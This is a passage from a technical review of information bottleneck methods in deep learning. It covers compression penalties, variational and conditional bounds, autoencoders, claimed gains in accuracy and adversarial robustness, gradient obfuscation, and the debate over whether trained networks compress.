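Kirsch and colleagues add one of these bounds, multiplied by a weight $\gamma$, to the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

| Penalty | Formula | What it bounds | Weight for a given $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional log-variance | $\mathbb{E}_{p(y)}\sum_i \tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\,\mathrm{Var}[Z_i\mid y])$ | $H[Z\mid Y]$ | $\gamma = 1/(\beta-1)$ |
| Log-variance | $\sum_i \tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\,\mathrm{Var}[Z_i])$ | $H[Z]$ | $\gamma = 1/\beta$ |
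| Squared norm | $\mathbb{E}\lVert Z\rVert^2$ | $H[Z]$, after multiplying by $\pi$ | None |

The weights on the two log-variance penalties come from the canonical forms of the deterministic bottleneck. This makes $\gamma$ interpretable, but the solution can still differ from that of the exact objective because the bounds are loose.

The squared norm has no such correspondence. If $q$ is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $1/(2c)$, the cross-entropy bound becomes

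$$H[Z] \;\le\; c\,\mathbb{E}\lVert Z\rVert^2 + \frac{k}{2}\ln\frac{\pi}{c}$$

for any positive $c$. The constant doesn't affect training, so a weight of $\gamma = 0.01$ could stand for $\beta = 50$ with $c = 1/2$, or for $\beta = 314$ with $c = \pi$. Kirsch and colleagues found a useful range by trial and error and used values from $10^{-6}$ to 10. They nevertheless featured this penalty because it is trivial to implement: add noise to the activations, square them, and add the sum to the loss.

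The log-variance penalties use variances estimated from the current batch. A batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images has only about 13 per category. If the activations are Gaussian, estimating half the log-variance from 13 samples gives a value that is too low by 0.043 nats on average, or 11 nats over 256 dimensions, so the computed penalty isn't strictly an upper bound. The random error in the estimates matters more for training than this nearly constant offset. Kirsch and colleagues blamed it for the weaker results of the conditional version, which improved when they doubled the batch size.

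### The variational bottleneck and the rate

Alemi and colleagues had approached the compression term differently in 2016. They bounded the preserved information $I[X;Z]$ directly, without going through an entropy. The obstacle is again $p(z)$, the distribution of representations over all inputs, and they replaced it with a distribution $r(z)$ of their own choosing. The resulting penalty is the rate:

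$$R = \mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\, D\bigl(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\bigr).$$

Multiplying and dividing by $p(z)$ inside the logarithm splits it into two parts:

$$R = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(z\mid x)}{p(z)}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(z)}{r(z)}\right] = I[X;Z] + D\bigl(p(z)\,\|\,r(z)\bigr).$$

The divergence is never negative, so the rate is an upper bound on the preserved information. A low rate therefore guarantees that the representation is compressed, but a high one may only mean that $r$ is a poor match for the distribution of $Z$. The name "rate" comes from *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017), which interprets $R$ as the extra message length from encoding samples of $Z$ with a code designed for $r$.

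Their encoder outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each dimension of $Z$. To draw a sample, it computes $z_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i\epsilon_i$ from standard Gaussian noise $\epsilon_i$. The randomness then doesn't depend on the network's parameters, and ordinary gradient training works. For $r$ they used a unit Gaussian, with mean zero and variance one in every dimension, which gives each input the penalty

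$$D\bigl(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\bigr) = \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \ln\sigma_i^2\bigr).$$

The training objective is $H_\theta[Y\mid Z] + \gamma R$, with $\gamma$ equal to $1/\beta$ in the notation of the original bottleneck. (Alemi and colleagues call this weight $\beta$.)

The network can't avoid this penalty by shrinking the representation. If it divides both the means and the noise by 10, the term $-\ln\sigma_i^2$ increases, and the rate can't fall below $I[X;Z]$, which rescaling doesn't change. The penalty also keeps the noise from disappearing, since a noiseless encoder would have an infinite rate. When Alemi and colleagues lowered the penalty's weight towards zero, the learned noise tended to vanish and the network became nearly deterministic.

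The rate and the squared norm are closely related. Writing out the logarithm of the unit Gaussian gives

$$R = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\lVert Z\rVert^2 + \frac{k}{2}\ln(2\pi) - H[Z\mid X].$$

With a deterministic encoder and fixed noise, $H[Z\mid X]$ is the entropy of the noise, which is the same for every input. The variational penalty is then half the squared norm of $Z$ plus a constant. For zero-entropy noise, the constant is 0.919 nats per dimension, so it adds 235 nats to the reported rate of a 256-dimensional network, regardless of what the network has learned.

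A weight of 0.02 on the rate therefore has the same effect as 0.01 on the squared norm. Kirsch and colleagues saw this factor of two when they compared the methods on Permutation-MNIST, even though their variational network learned its noise levels. The equivalence isn't exact for such networks, because the rate includes a term missing from the squared norm, $-H[Z\mid X]$, which rewards randomness in the encoder.

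With zero-entropy noise and no other randomness, the log-variance penalty also equals a rate, the one for the best Gaussian $r$ with independent dimensions, refitted to each batch. The squared-norm penalty uses a fixed Gaussian, which is simpler but gives a looser bound.

### One distribution per class

A single Gaussian is a poor description of a representation with ten clusters. Fischer used a separate distribution $b(z\mid y)$ for each label, which he called the backward encoder because it predicts the representation from the label. The penalty becomes

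$$\mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}\,D\bigl(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,b(z\mid y)\bigr) = I[X;Z\mid Y] + \mathbb{E}_{p(y)}\,D\bigl(p(z\mid y)\,\|\,b(z\mid y)\bigr),$$

an upper bound on the redundant information. In a later version by Fischer and Alemi, an existing classifier outputs the mean of $Z$, the noise has unit variance, and each class has one learned Gaussian of fixed variance. If that variance is also one, the penalty is half the squared distance from the encoder's output to the centre of its class. The network can then place the classes far apart without paying for the distance, and pays only for spread within a class.

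The conditional log-variance penalty serves nearly the same purpose. Kirsch and colleagues point out that it takes the class statistics from the batch instead of learning them, which gives a looser bound but is easier to compute and optimise. The learned version is still used. *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (2026), for example, applies it to networks whose units communicate in discrete pulses.

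Some recent work uses both penalties at once. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck* that a single limit on $I[X;Z]$ doesn't control how much of the information distinguishes between classes and how much distinguishes between inputs within a class. In the toy problem, for example, merging the wrong pairs preserves as much information about the input as merging the right ones, but more of it is redundant.

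However, the error term already separates these two encoders. Suppose we put weight $u$ on the preserved information and $v$ on the redundant information. Since $I[X;Z] = I[X;Z\mid Y] + H[Y] - H[Y\mid Z]$,

$$H[Y\mid Z] + u\,I[X;Z] + v\,I[X;Z\mid Y] = (1-u)\,H[Y\mid Z] + (u+v)\,I[X;Z\mid Y] + u\,H[Y].$$

For $u$ below 1, this is the canonical bottleneck with a compression weight of $(u+v)/(1-u)$. The second penalty adds nothing if the quantities are exact and each class has its own distribution, but it can still help by changing the bounds. It also changes the exact objective when several labels share a distribution, which Zhang and colleagues allow.

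### When are the bounds tight?

The rate equals $I[X;Z]$ exactly when $r(z) = p(z)$, and the conditional penalty equals $I[X;Z\mid Y]$ exactly when $b(z\mid y) = p(z\mid y)$ for every label. Geiger and Fischer combined these gaps with the classifier's error. Writing $q(y\mid z)$ for the classifier, the total excess of each training objective over the exact $I[X;Z]-\beta I[Y;Z]$ is

$$\text{variational:}\quad D\bigl(p(z)\,\|\,r(z)\bigr) + \beta\, D\bigl(p(y\mid z)\,\|\,q(y\mid z)\bigr),$$

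$$\text{conditional:}\quad D\bigl(p(z\mid y)\,\|\,b(z\mid y)\bigr) + (\beta-1)\, D\bigl(p(y\mid z)\,\|\,q(y\mid z)\bigr),$$

with each divergence averaged over whatever it is conditioned on.

Fischer and Alemi argued in *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) that the conditional bound is tighter, because a distribution that ignores the label gives a looser bound on $I[X;Z\mid Y]$. This is true of that term alone, but the variational objective bounds $I[X;Z]$ and compensates with a larger weight on the label information, so the comparison has to include both terms.

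To compare them fairly, let $r$ be the mixture of the class distributions, $r(z)=\sum_y p(y)\,b(z\mid y)$. These class distributions also imply label probabilities, $b(y\mid z) = p(y)\,b(z\mid y)/r(z)$. The chain rule for divergences then gives

$$D\bigl(p(z\mid y)\,\|\,b(z\mid y)\bigr) = D\bigl(p(z)\,\|\,r(z)\bigr) + D\bigl(p(y\mid z)\,\|\,b(y\mid z)\bigr).$$

So the conditional penalty has the larger gap, by exactly the error in the implied label probabilities. If the network uses those probabilities as its classifier, this extra error offsets the smaller weight $\beta-1$, and the two totals are equal. The variational version can then only gain from being free to choose a different classifier or $r$. This agrees with a theorem of Geiger and Fischer. With the mixture as $r$, the conditional bound is tighter exactly when the implied label probabilities have a smaller error than the classifier.

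In practice $r$ is often a single Gaussian rather than a mixture, which favours the conditional version. If all the annotators in the toy problem agreed, each label would correspond to one cluster, and one Gaussian per label would fit the representation exactly. A single Gaussian for both clusters would still overstate the information by 0.754 nats at $m = 1$.

The gap also affects what the network learns. Training lowers the whole rate, so it pushes $p(z)$ towards $r(z)$ as well as reducing the information. Geiger and Fischer note that if the dimensions of $r$ are independent, the penalty encourages independent dimensions in the representation, although neither bottleneck objective requires this. Whether independence helps depends on the task, but any benefit from it doesn't come from compression.

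Some methods don't require choosing $r$. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (Domb, 2026) estimates the compression terms from the distribution of representations in each batch. If we approximate $p(z)$ by averaging $p(z\mid x)$ over a batch that includes the current image, the estimated information can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 4.85 nats for 128 images. *Exact Rate-Distortion in Autoencoders via Echo Noise* (2019) replaces the Gaussian noise with a kind of noise for which the mutual information has an exact formula.

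### The variational autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a representation, without any labels. In a variational autoencoder the encoder is random, and the decoder outputs a distribution $q(x\mid z)$ over inputs. New images come from drawing $z$ from $r(z)$ and decoding it. The usual training objective follows from writing the joint entropy of $X$ and $Z$ in two ways:

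$$H[X] + H[Z\mid X] = H[X,Z] = H[Z] + H[X\mid Z].$$

Rearranging this and replacing each unknown term with its upper bound,

$$H[X] = H[X\mid Z] + I[X;Z] \;\le\; H_\theta[X\mid Z] + R .$$

The first term on the right is the reconstruction loss, or distortion, which is the average surprise of the true input under the decoder. The second is the rate. Their sum is the negative of the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, which variational autoencoders maximise. The sum exceeds the entropy of the data by two divergences, one for an imperfect decoder and one for the mismatch between $p(z)$ and $r(z)$.

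The sum doesn't determine how much the representation should keep. The results below are for the four inputs, with ideal decoders and an ideal $r$.

| Representation | Distortion | Rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four apart | 0 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| $a$ with $b$, $c$ with $d$ | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| Constant | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 |

The constant representation is useless, but it scores as well as the others. This is the same tie as in the noiseless bottleneck at $\beta = 1$, with the input as the target. Weighting the rate by a value other than 1 breaks the tie, but with ideal components the encoder then keeps either all the information about the input or none of it.

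Alemi, Poole and colleagues showed that the problem occurs in training. They generated data from a hidden binary variable that shared 0.5 nats of information with each observation, and trained a model flexible enough to fit the data with or without its representation. Maximising the ELBO reproduced the data distribution almost perfectly, but the rate was only 0.0002 nats. When they penalised the difference between the rate and a target of 0.5, the same model reached 0.4999 nats and recovered the two hidden groups. The results were essentially the same across dozens of random starting points. *The Diffusion Encoder* (2026) describes the same failure, known as posterior collapse. A powerful decoder can model the data without $Z$, so little counteracts the penalty on the encoder.

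Zero-entropy noise simplifies the autoencoder too. Since $H[Z\mid X]$ is then non-negative, $H[X] \le H_\theta[X\mid Z] + H[Z]$, and Kirsch and colleagues replace $H[Z]$ with the squared norm to obtain the objective

$$H_\theta[X\mid Z] + \mathbb{E}\lVert Z\rVert^2 .$$

Ghosh and colleagues had already arrived at this objective without information theory and tested it in 2019, with results in line with those of ordinary variational autoencoders. After training, they fitted a separate distribution to the representations and drew new samples from it. When an autoencoder generates images from $r(z)$ instead, a mismatch between $p(z)$ and $r(z)$ gives the decoder representations unlike any it was trained on, whereas in a classifier the mismatch only loosens a bound.

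## Does a compression penalty make a better classifier?

Compression penalties take little computation. Researchers have tested whether they reduce mistakes on ordinary test images, images degraded by blur or fog, and images deliberately altered to fool the network. The results differ across the three types of image.

### Accuracy, 2016–2020

Alemi and colleagues ran the first test on MNIST in 2016. Their baseline, with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, misclassified 1.38% of the test images. Adding a noisy 256-dimensional representation and the variational penalty, with a weight of 0.001, reduced this to 1.13%, or 25 fewer mistakes on 10,000 images. Dropout gave 1.34%. Pereyra and colleagues had reached 1.17% by penalising confident predictions, four more mistakes than the bottleneck. The error rose sharply once the weight exceeded about 0.01, where the preserved information fell below $\ln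 10 = 2.303$ nats, too little to tell ten equally common classes apart. Alemi and colleagues said it would take much more experimentation to establish whether their regulariser was the best.

Kirsch and colleagues repeated the variational experiment with five trials and could not reproduce the 1.13%. They did reach it when they trained networks with their own penalties, but those networks also used dropout and a different training schedule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

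In 2020 Fischer compared two strengths of the conditional penalty on CIFAR-10. A weight of $\gamma = 1$ gave 97.51% accuracy, and $\gamma = 0.0067$ gave 97.06%. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10.1, a separate test set, where the accuracies were 93.6% and 91.9%. Each figure comes from the best of three networks, chosen by test accuracy.

In the largest of these early studies, *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, Fischer and Alemi trained 86 networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They compared ordinary cross-entropy to the conditional penalty on six versions of a standard architecture. The table gives error rates in percent, without the penalty and then with it. Four of the six versions used AutoAugment, which distorts the training images to add variety.

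| Network | Clean images | Corrupted images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, no AutoAugment | 24.0 → 22.8 | 60.9 → 56.9 | 99.5 → 91.0 |
| ResNet50 | 22.5 → 21.9 | 50.8 → 49.0 | 99.4 → 97.3 |
| ResNet50, double width | 21.8 → 20.2 | 48.9 → 45.5 | 99.4 → 93.2 |
| ResNet152, no AutoAugment | 22.4 → 21.6 | 56.8 → 51.9 | 99.4 → 83.8 |
| ResNet152 | 20.7 → 19.9 | 45.2 → 43.3 | 99.4 → 83.8 |
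| ResNet152, double width | 20.7 → 19.3 | 45.5 → 41.8 | 99.3 → 79.3 |

The penalty lowered the error on clean images by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points. Part of this gain is probably due to selection, because each penalised figure is the best result from ten penalty weights, chosen by clean test accuracy, while each baseline is a single run. The best of ten equally good networks scores on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, selection alone would produce a gain of 0.3 points. All six versions improved by more than that.

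The gains were larger, at 1.8 to 4.9 points, on the corrupted images, which have added noise, blur, snow, compression artefacts and similar damage. AutoAugment helped more than the penalty did, lowering the ResNet50 baseline's corruption error by 10.1 points.

### Deliberate attacks

An adversarial attack changes an image slightly so that the network misclassifies it. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign attack, takes one step in the direction that raises the loss:

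$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \text{loss}\bigr).$$

Each pixel changes by at most $\epsilon$. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and returns to the permitted range after each one. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack.

Alemi and colleagues offered an intuition for why a bottleneck would help. They argued that a noisy representation tends to block small, idiosyncratic changes to the input, and their networks did resist adversarial attacks better than deterministic ones.

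Fischer and Alemi obtained more striking results on CIFAR-10. They trained 25 networks with different penalty weights. The eight with the strongest penalties did no better than chance, but the others classified 93.9% to 95.1% of clean images correctly, against 94.4% for the baseline. When the images were attacked using projected gradient descent, the baseline's accuracy fell to 8%. Many of the penalised networks withstood the attack better than a network that Madry and colleagues had trained on images attacked in the same way, a method called adversarial training. That network classified only 87.3% of clean images correctly, so the bottleneck seemed to provide robustness without reducing accuracy on clean images.

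Kirsch and colleagues tested the squared-norm penalty on CIFAR-10 with four attacks, including the two described above, and counted an image as robust only if the network still classified it correctly under all four. As a control, they used weight decay, a standard penalty on the size of the weights, with the same zero-entropy noise. The squared-norm penalty made the networks significantly more robust at similar clean accuracy, while weight decay made them less robust than a plain network without noise. Robustness was highest at intermediate compression. Preserving too much information made networks less robust, and preserving too little reduced both robustness and clean accuracy.

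They also trained networks on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with full-sized photographs, and reached 90% test accuracy. That experiment showed that the penalty controls compression on larger images, but it included no attacks.

### Did the attacks work properly?

An attack can fail even when an allowed change to the image would fool the network. All four attacks that Kirsch and colleagues used follow the gradient of the loss. If the loss around the image is nearly flat or very jagged, the gradient is a poor guide to which changes would work. Random noise in the network also makes the gradient unreliable, because each gradient is correct only for one draw of the noise. This problem is called gradient obfuscation.

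In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, Korshunova, Stutz, Alemi and colleagues (2021) tested the adversarial robustness of both the variational and the conditional bottleneck. On MNIST, where pixels range from 0 to 1, they allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.5. An attacker can then turn every image into the same solid grey, so no classifier should do better than guessing, which is right 10% of the time. The bottleneck networks scored above 10%, so the attack was missing changes that would have worked. With a smaller limit of 0.2, repeating projected gradient descent from enough random starting points reduced robust accuracy to zero.

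On CIFAR-10, some plain networks with no defence did better under the usual attack than the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues. Korshunova and colleagues then used a stronger combination of attacks, with several loss functions and many restarts. The accuracy of the plain networks fell to zero. That of the conditional bottleneck networks varied widely between random seeds, and the best kept 15.8%. Some were therefore better than no defence, but the earlier comparison with adversarial training had been far too favourable. Plots of the loss around a test image showed large flat regions, which explains why the gradients were of so little use.

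Fischer and Alemi had switched off the noise for testing, so randomness can't explain their results, though a flat loss still can. Korshunova and colleagues did not repeat the ImageNet attacks or test the squared-norm penalty, so the robustness results for both come from the kind of attack that had proved unreliable.

Later papers often check for obfuscation, but the common checks are weak. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) lists four, but two of them are the same test of whether a one-step attack does less damage than a many-step one. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) examined a different defence, which injects noise with learned strength, and found that it passed a standard five-point checklist even though obfuscation was the main source of its robustness. The paper recommends adding attacks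 that average the gradient over many draws of the noise.

Gradient obfuscation can't explain the gains on corrupted images, because corruptions such as fog don't depend on the network's gradient.

### Noise, small activations or compression?

One possible explanation is the noise, which Fischer and Alemi added when training the penalised networks but not the baselines. Their ImageNet table therefore doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the noise. Two other results suggest that noise alone is not enough. Kirsch and colleagues' weight-decay networks had the same noise as the penalised ones but were less robust. In Fischer and Alemi's CIFAR-10 experiment, robustness tended to rise with the penalty weight even though the variance of the noise stayed the same. These robustness measurements came from the unreliable attack, however.

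These experiments lack a control that adds the noise without the penalty and fixes the size of the activations, for example by rescaling every representation to the same length. Training with noise and no penalty would be an incomplete control, because the network could enlarge its activations until the noise no longer mattered.

The size of the activations might also affect robustness independently of compression. Varying the weight of the squared-norm penalty can't test this, because with fixed noise the weight changes both the size of the activations and the compression. Removing the noise could test it, because shrinking a noiseless representation doesn't compress it, so any gain in robustness would need another cause. Kirsch and colleagues did train networks without noise, but they measured compression and overfitting, not robustness.

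In their comparison with weight decay, the two kinds of network followed similar paths in the information plane but differed greatly in robustness. Estimates of information in 256 dimensions are rough, but if these are even approximately right, the amount of preserved information can't be the only thing that determines robustness.

There is also a theoretical reason for doubt, since mutual information ignores how similar two inputs are. Suppose the label determines the colour of two pixels. One is black or white, and the other is one of two nearly identical greys. An encoder that copies the first pixel has the same $I[X;Z]$ and $I[Y;Z]$ as one that copies the second, but a tiny change to the image flips the output of only the second.

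Even when the exact objective favours the robust feature, training may not find it. Korshunova and colleagues built a problem with two input features. The sign of the first always gives the label, and its magnitude ranges up to 10. The second has the right sign only 90% of the time, and its magnitude never exceeds 1. The ideal bottleneck would keep only the sign of the first feature, which is 0.693 nats. The trained variational bottleneck also used the second, so shifting that feature by 1 was an effective attack. They could not tell whether the optimiser, the approximate objective or something else was responsible.

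### Results from 2025 and 2026

Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues (2025), in *The Supervised Information Bottleneck*, compared penalties on otherwise identical networks. They froze a trained encoder and trained only the layers above it, with five runs per setting. The image model was an ImageNet classifier with 77.2% accuracy, and the text model was BERT, a 2018 language model, fine-tuned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones with 93.0% accuracy. The penalties mostly reduced accuracy, unlike in the ImageNet study of Fischer and Alemi, who trained whole networks from scratch. A new version of the penalty that also rewards less confident predictions lost less accuracy and in one case beat the baseline.

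All the penalties improved resistance to the attacks that Weingarten and colleagues tried. The text attacks misspell words or swap in synonyms. In one case, replacing "astounding" with "dumbfounding" made the unprotected model classify a positive review as negative. These attacks don't follow gradients through the network, so obfuscation in the usual sense is a less likely explanation, although they depend on the model's output probabilities, which can also mislead. The text attacks covered only 200 reviews. For images, Weingarten and colleagues left projected gradient descent and stronger attacks to future work, so the main objection to the earlier image results also applies to theirs.

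*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) applies the penalty to concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people can understand, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predict the class from those concepts. The concept layer can also carry other information about the image, which makes the explanation misleading. Galliamov and colleagues penalised the information that the concepts carry about the input, testing two versions of the penalty on seven model variants. On a dataset of bird species, class accuracy rose in all 14 comparisons, for example from 76.1% to 77.7% for one of the strongest models. On a dataset of animals, it rose in six, fell in seven and stayed the same in one, so their summary that the penalised models "consistently outperform" the originals is too strong. They also report that less unrelated information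 leaked into the concepts, which may matter more than a point of accuracy for a model meant to be interpretable.

Ning, Wang and colleagues argue in *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation* (2026) that a tight bottleneck discards weak but useful features along with the noise. Optimizing the exact objective has this effect. In Goldfeld and Polyanskiy's Gaussian example, a strong enough penalty removes the weakest direction, even though that direction carries 0.053 nats about the target. Whether this matters depends on how much data there is, because with few examples a network can't reliably distinguish a weak feature from noise.

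Ning and colleagues' experiments partly fit this account. With 100 CIFAR-10 training images, the variational bottleneck raised accuracy from 23.3% to 25.8%, and with 1,000 images from 45.1% to 48.4%. When predicting concrete strength, it raised the share of variance explained from 0.21 to 0.27 with 30 examples, but lowered it from 0.886 to 0.877 with 500. On synthetic data with deliberately weak features, it did worse than a plain network at three of four training sizes. However, an earlier method designed to retain more features did about as badly on that data, so lost features may not be the whole explanation.

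### What to expect in practice

A compression penalty is reasonable to try when training an image classifier from scratch, though data augmentation is the better first step. The penalty may improve accuracy by about one percentage point, and by somewhat more on degraded images, but the evidence for gains of this size is from 2020. It is more likely to help when labelled data are scarce. Adding it on top of a frozen encoder will probably reduce accuracy.

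The penalty's weight must be tuned, because the best value depends on the noise, the size of the network and the amount of data. Fischer and Alemi found that larger networks could tolerate stronger penalties.

A compression penalty is not a defence against a determined attacker. Adversarial training is more dependable, but it can reduce accuracy on clean images. In the CIFAR-10 example of Madry and colleagues, that accuracy fell from 95.5% to 87.3%. Korshunova and colleagues suggested combining the two methods. Anyone who combines them should test the result with many restarts, several loss functions and, if the network is random, gradients averaged over the noise.

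## Do trained networks compress, and can it be measured?

Compression penalties force a network to discard information about its input. Tishby and Zaslavsky suggested in 2015 that ordinary training does this without a penalty. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that it does, and argued that this is why deep networks work well on new data. Other researchers soon found that whether compression appeared depended on the network and on how they measured it.

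### The two-phase claim

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained a network to sort patterns of 12 binary digits into two classes. There are only 4,096 such patterns, so they could average over all of them. The hidden layers narrowed towards the output, and each hidden unit applied tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. To estimate information, they divided this range into 30 equal bins and treated activations in the same bin as identical. The binned representation is a discrete function of the input, so its preserved information is its entropy, which they found by counting.

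In the information plane, training had two phases. In the first, the layers gained information about both the input and the label while the training error fell quickly. In the second, which took up most of the training, they lost information about the input but kept what they had about the label. By the end, the layers lay close to the optimal bottleneck curve, with deeper layers at lower values of $\beta$. These results were averages over 50 networks with different starting weights and training samples.

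Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the second phase to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a small random batch of examples. Early in training, most batches change the weights in similar ways. Once the error is small, differences between batches dominate the updates, and the weights wander randomly. They argued that this wandering maximises the entropy of the weights subject to a low training error, which maximises $H[X\mid Z]$ and so minimises $I[X;Z]$. When they varied the batch size, compression started later in the runs where the wandering started later.

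Even in these experiments, compression did not always help. With a small training set, the second phase also removed information about the label. Alomrani describes the network in this case as first overfitting and then losing important information.

### Infinite or constant information

Without the bins, there would have been no finite values to plot. If the input is continuous and the network has no noise, a representation typically specifies some feature of the input to unlimited precision, so $I[X;Z]$ is infinite. Rana Ali Amjad and Bernhard Geiger proved this for deterministic networks with any of the standard activation functions, as Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) note in *Information Bottleneck*.

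Treating a finite dataset as the whole distribution makes the information finite but uninformative. If all $N$ inputs have different representations, then $Z$ identifies the input, and

$$I[X;Z] = H[X] = \ln N .$$

For the 4,096 patterns this is 8.318 nats. A noiseless network with an invertible activation function almost always maps different inputs to different activations, even before training, so the value is the same whether the network has learned the rule, memorised the labels or learned nothing. The information about the label is constant too.

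Treating a continuous representation as if it were discrete is no solution, since this is the mistake that produced a negative mutual information earlier. The result also changes with the scale of the weights. If $X$ is spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 and a unit without noise computes $Z = wX$ for some positive weight $w$, setting $H[Z\mid X]$ to zero gives

$$I[X;Z] \overset{?}{=} H[Z] - 0 = \ln(0.1\,w).$$

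This is $-2.303$ nats at $w = 1$, 0 at $w = 10$ and 2.303 at $w = 100$. The increase with weight looks like learning, but the true information is infinite at every positive weight.

Researchers have to blur the representation, by binning it or assuming noise, to get a finite number that changes during training. The result then depends on an arbitrary choice of resolution, unless the noise is part of the network, as in the penalised networks described earlier.

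### Saturating and rectified units

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, showed how binning can produce compression. They considered a single unit that multiplies a standard Gaussian input by a weight $w$ and applies tanh, and they sorted its output into the same 30 bins. The calculation takes only the Gaussian distribution function:

| Weight $w$ | Information after binning |
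|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.83 |
| 1 | 3.38 |
| 10 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 0.80 |

At small weights, the outputs fall into a few bins near zero. At $w = 1$, they are spread almost evenly, and the information is close to its maximum of $\ln 30 = 3.40$ nats. At large weights, the unit saturates, so nearly every output is close to −1 or 1 and the information approaches that of a coin flip, 0.693 nats. Weights usually grow during training, so a tanh network can pass through both phases of the information plane just because its units saturate. Yet tanh is invertible, so the unbinned output determines the input at every weight in the table.

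Most modern networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged, so they saturate only on the negative side. With bins of fixed width, half the inputs in the one-unit example land at zero, while the other half spread over more bins as the weight grows. Each tenfold increase in the weight adds about 1.15 nats of information, half of $\ln 10$, so there is no compression.

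Full networks behaved the same way. Saxe and colleagues reproduced the two phases with tanh, but with ReLUs the hidden layers' information about the input only rose. They saw the same difference in larger networks trained on MNIST, where they estimated information by assuming a little Gaussian noise instead of binning. The ReLU networks still generalised well.

Saxe and colleagues tested the other parts of the theory separately. To test the role of randomness, they computed each update from the whole training set, which leaves nothing random in the updates. The tanh networks still compressed about as much as before. ReLU and linear networks went through the same change from consistent to noisy gradients without compressing. Saxe and colleagues also found a gap in the theoretical argument. There is no general reason why maximising the entropy of the distribution over weights, which describes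 how the results of different training runs vary, should maximise $H[X\mid Z]$, the uncertainty about the input given the representation in one trained network.

Compression did not predict generalisation either. Two linear networks had similar information curves and neither compressed, but one generalised well and the other overfitted badly. A tanh network trained on 30% of the patterns compressed strongly but still overfitted.

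Another experiment by Saxe and colleagues explains why the theory was plausible. They gave a linear network 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones that were pure noise. Information about the irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, but total information about the input didn't fall. The network discarded the irrelevant inputs while learning to use the relevant ones, not in a later phase.

### What the original side replied

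Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby objected during the public review of the paper by Saxe and colleagues, in a comment titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". They presented a ReLU network that did show two phases, and attributed the disagreement to poor estimates of mutual information. Shwartz-Ziv's doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, gives the argument in more detail. Saxe and colleagues had used the same bins for all ReLU layers throughout training, extending up to the largest activation reached. Activations change greatly in size between layers and over time, so bins that suit one layer or stage can be much too coarse for another. Coarse bins early in training would make the initial information look too low and could hide a later fall.

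The thesis also cites studies that found compression with other methods. Chelombiev and colleagues adapted the bins to the activations and found compression in some ReLU networks, depending on the starting weights. Elad and colleagues found it on MNIST only when they trained with weight decay. Darlow and Storkey trained a second network to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the representations of a ResNet, and their estimate of the information rose briefly and then fell for a long time. But that estimate is a lower bound, so it also falls when the representation becomes harder to decode, even if no information is lost.

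Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues avoided the infinity by adding noise to the network during training as well as measurement, so that $I[X;Z]$ is finite and is a property of the network being trained. They observed compression in several such networks, including some with ReLUs, and traced it to clustering, in which the representations of inputs from the same class moved close enough together that the noise made them overlap. They also showed that binned estimates for ordinary networks measure clustering, which is probably the best interpretation of the original plots. Networks often cluster the representations of inputs from the same class, and this is a real and useful change, but a noiseless network loses no information by doing so.

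### Exact measurements

Lorenzen and colleagues removed the estimation problem in a different way, by training networks whose activations could take only 256 values. This made the representation discrete, so they could compute its information exactly by counting. In these networks the coarse resolution is part of the network itself, since each layer receives only the rounded values.

They repeated the experiment on the 4,096 patterns 50 times. The output layer compressed in both the tanh and ReLU networks. Among the hidden layers, only the last one of the tanh network did, which agrees with Saxe and colleagues' report that the hidden layers of ReLU networks have no compression phase. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) therefore slightly overstates the role of injected randomness when it attributes the compression in tanh networks to it, because some of that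 compression remains without bins or noise added for the measurement.

In most layers of the tanh network, the information stayed near its maximum. A layer of ten units with 256 values each has $2^{80}$ possible states, more than enough to keep 4,096 inputs apart. On MNIST, Lorenzen and colleagues obtained informative curves only by narrowing the network to two units, which limited its accuracy to about 90%. That network showed small compression phases in its ReLU layers. Wider networks were more than 95% accurate, but every layer except the last had the same maximal information throughout. If the networks people use lose almost no information, compression as measured by $I[X;Z]$ can't explain why they generalise.

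The same paper shows how much the usual estimates depend on the number of bins. With 100 bins, the ReLU network gave the curves that Saxe and colleagues had found. With 30 bins, a later layer could appear to contain more information about the label than an earlier one, which would violate the data-processing inequality.

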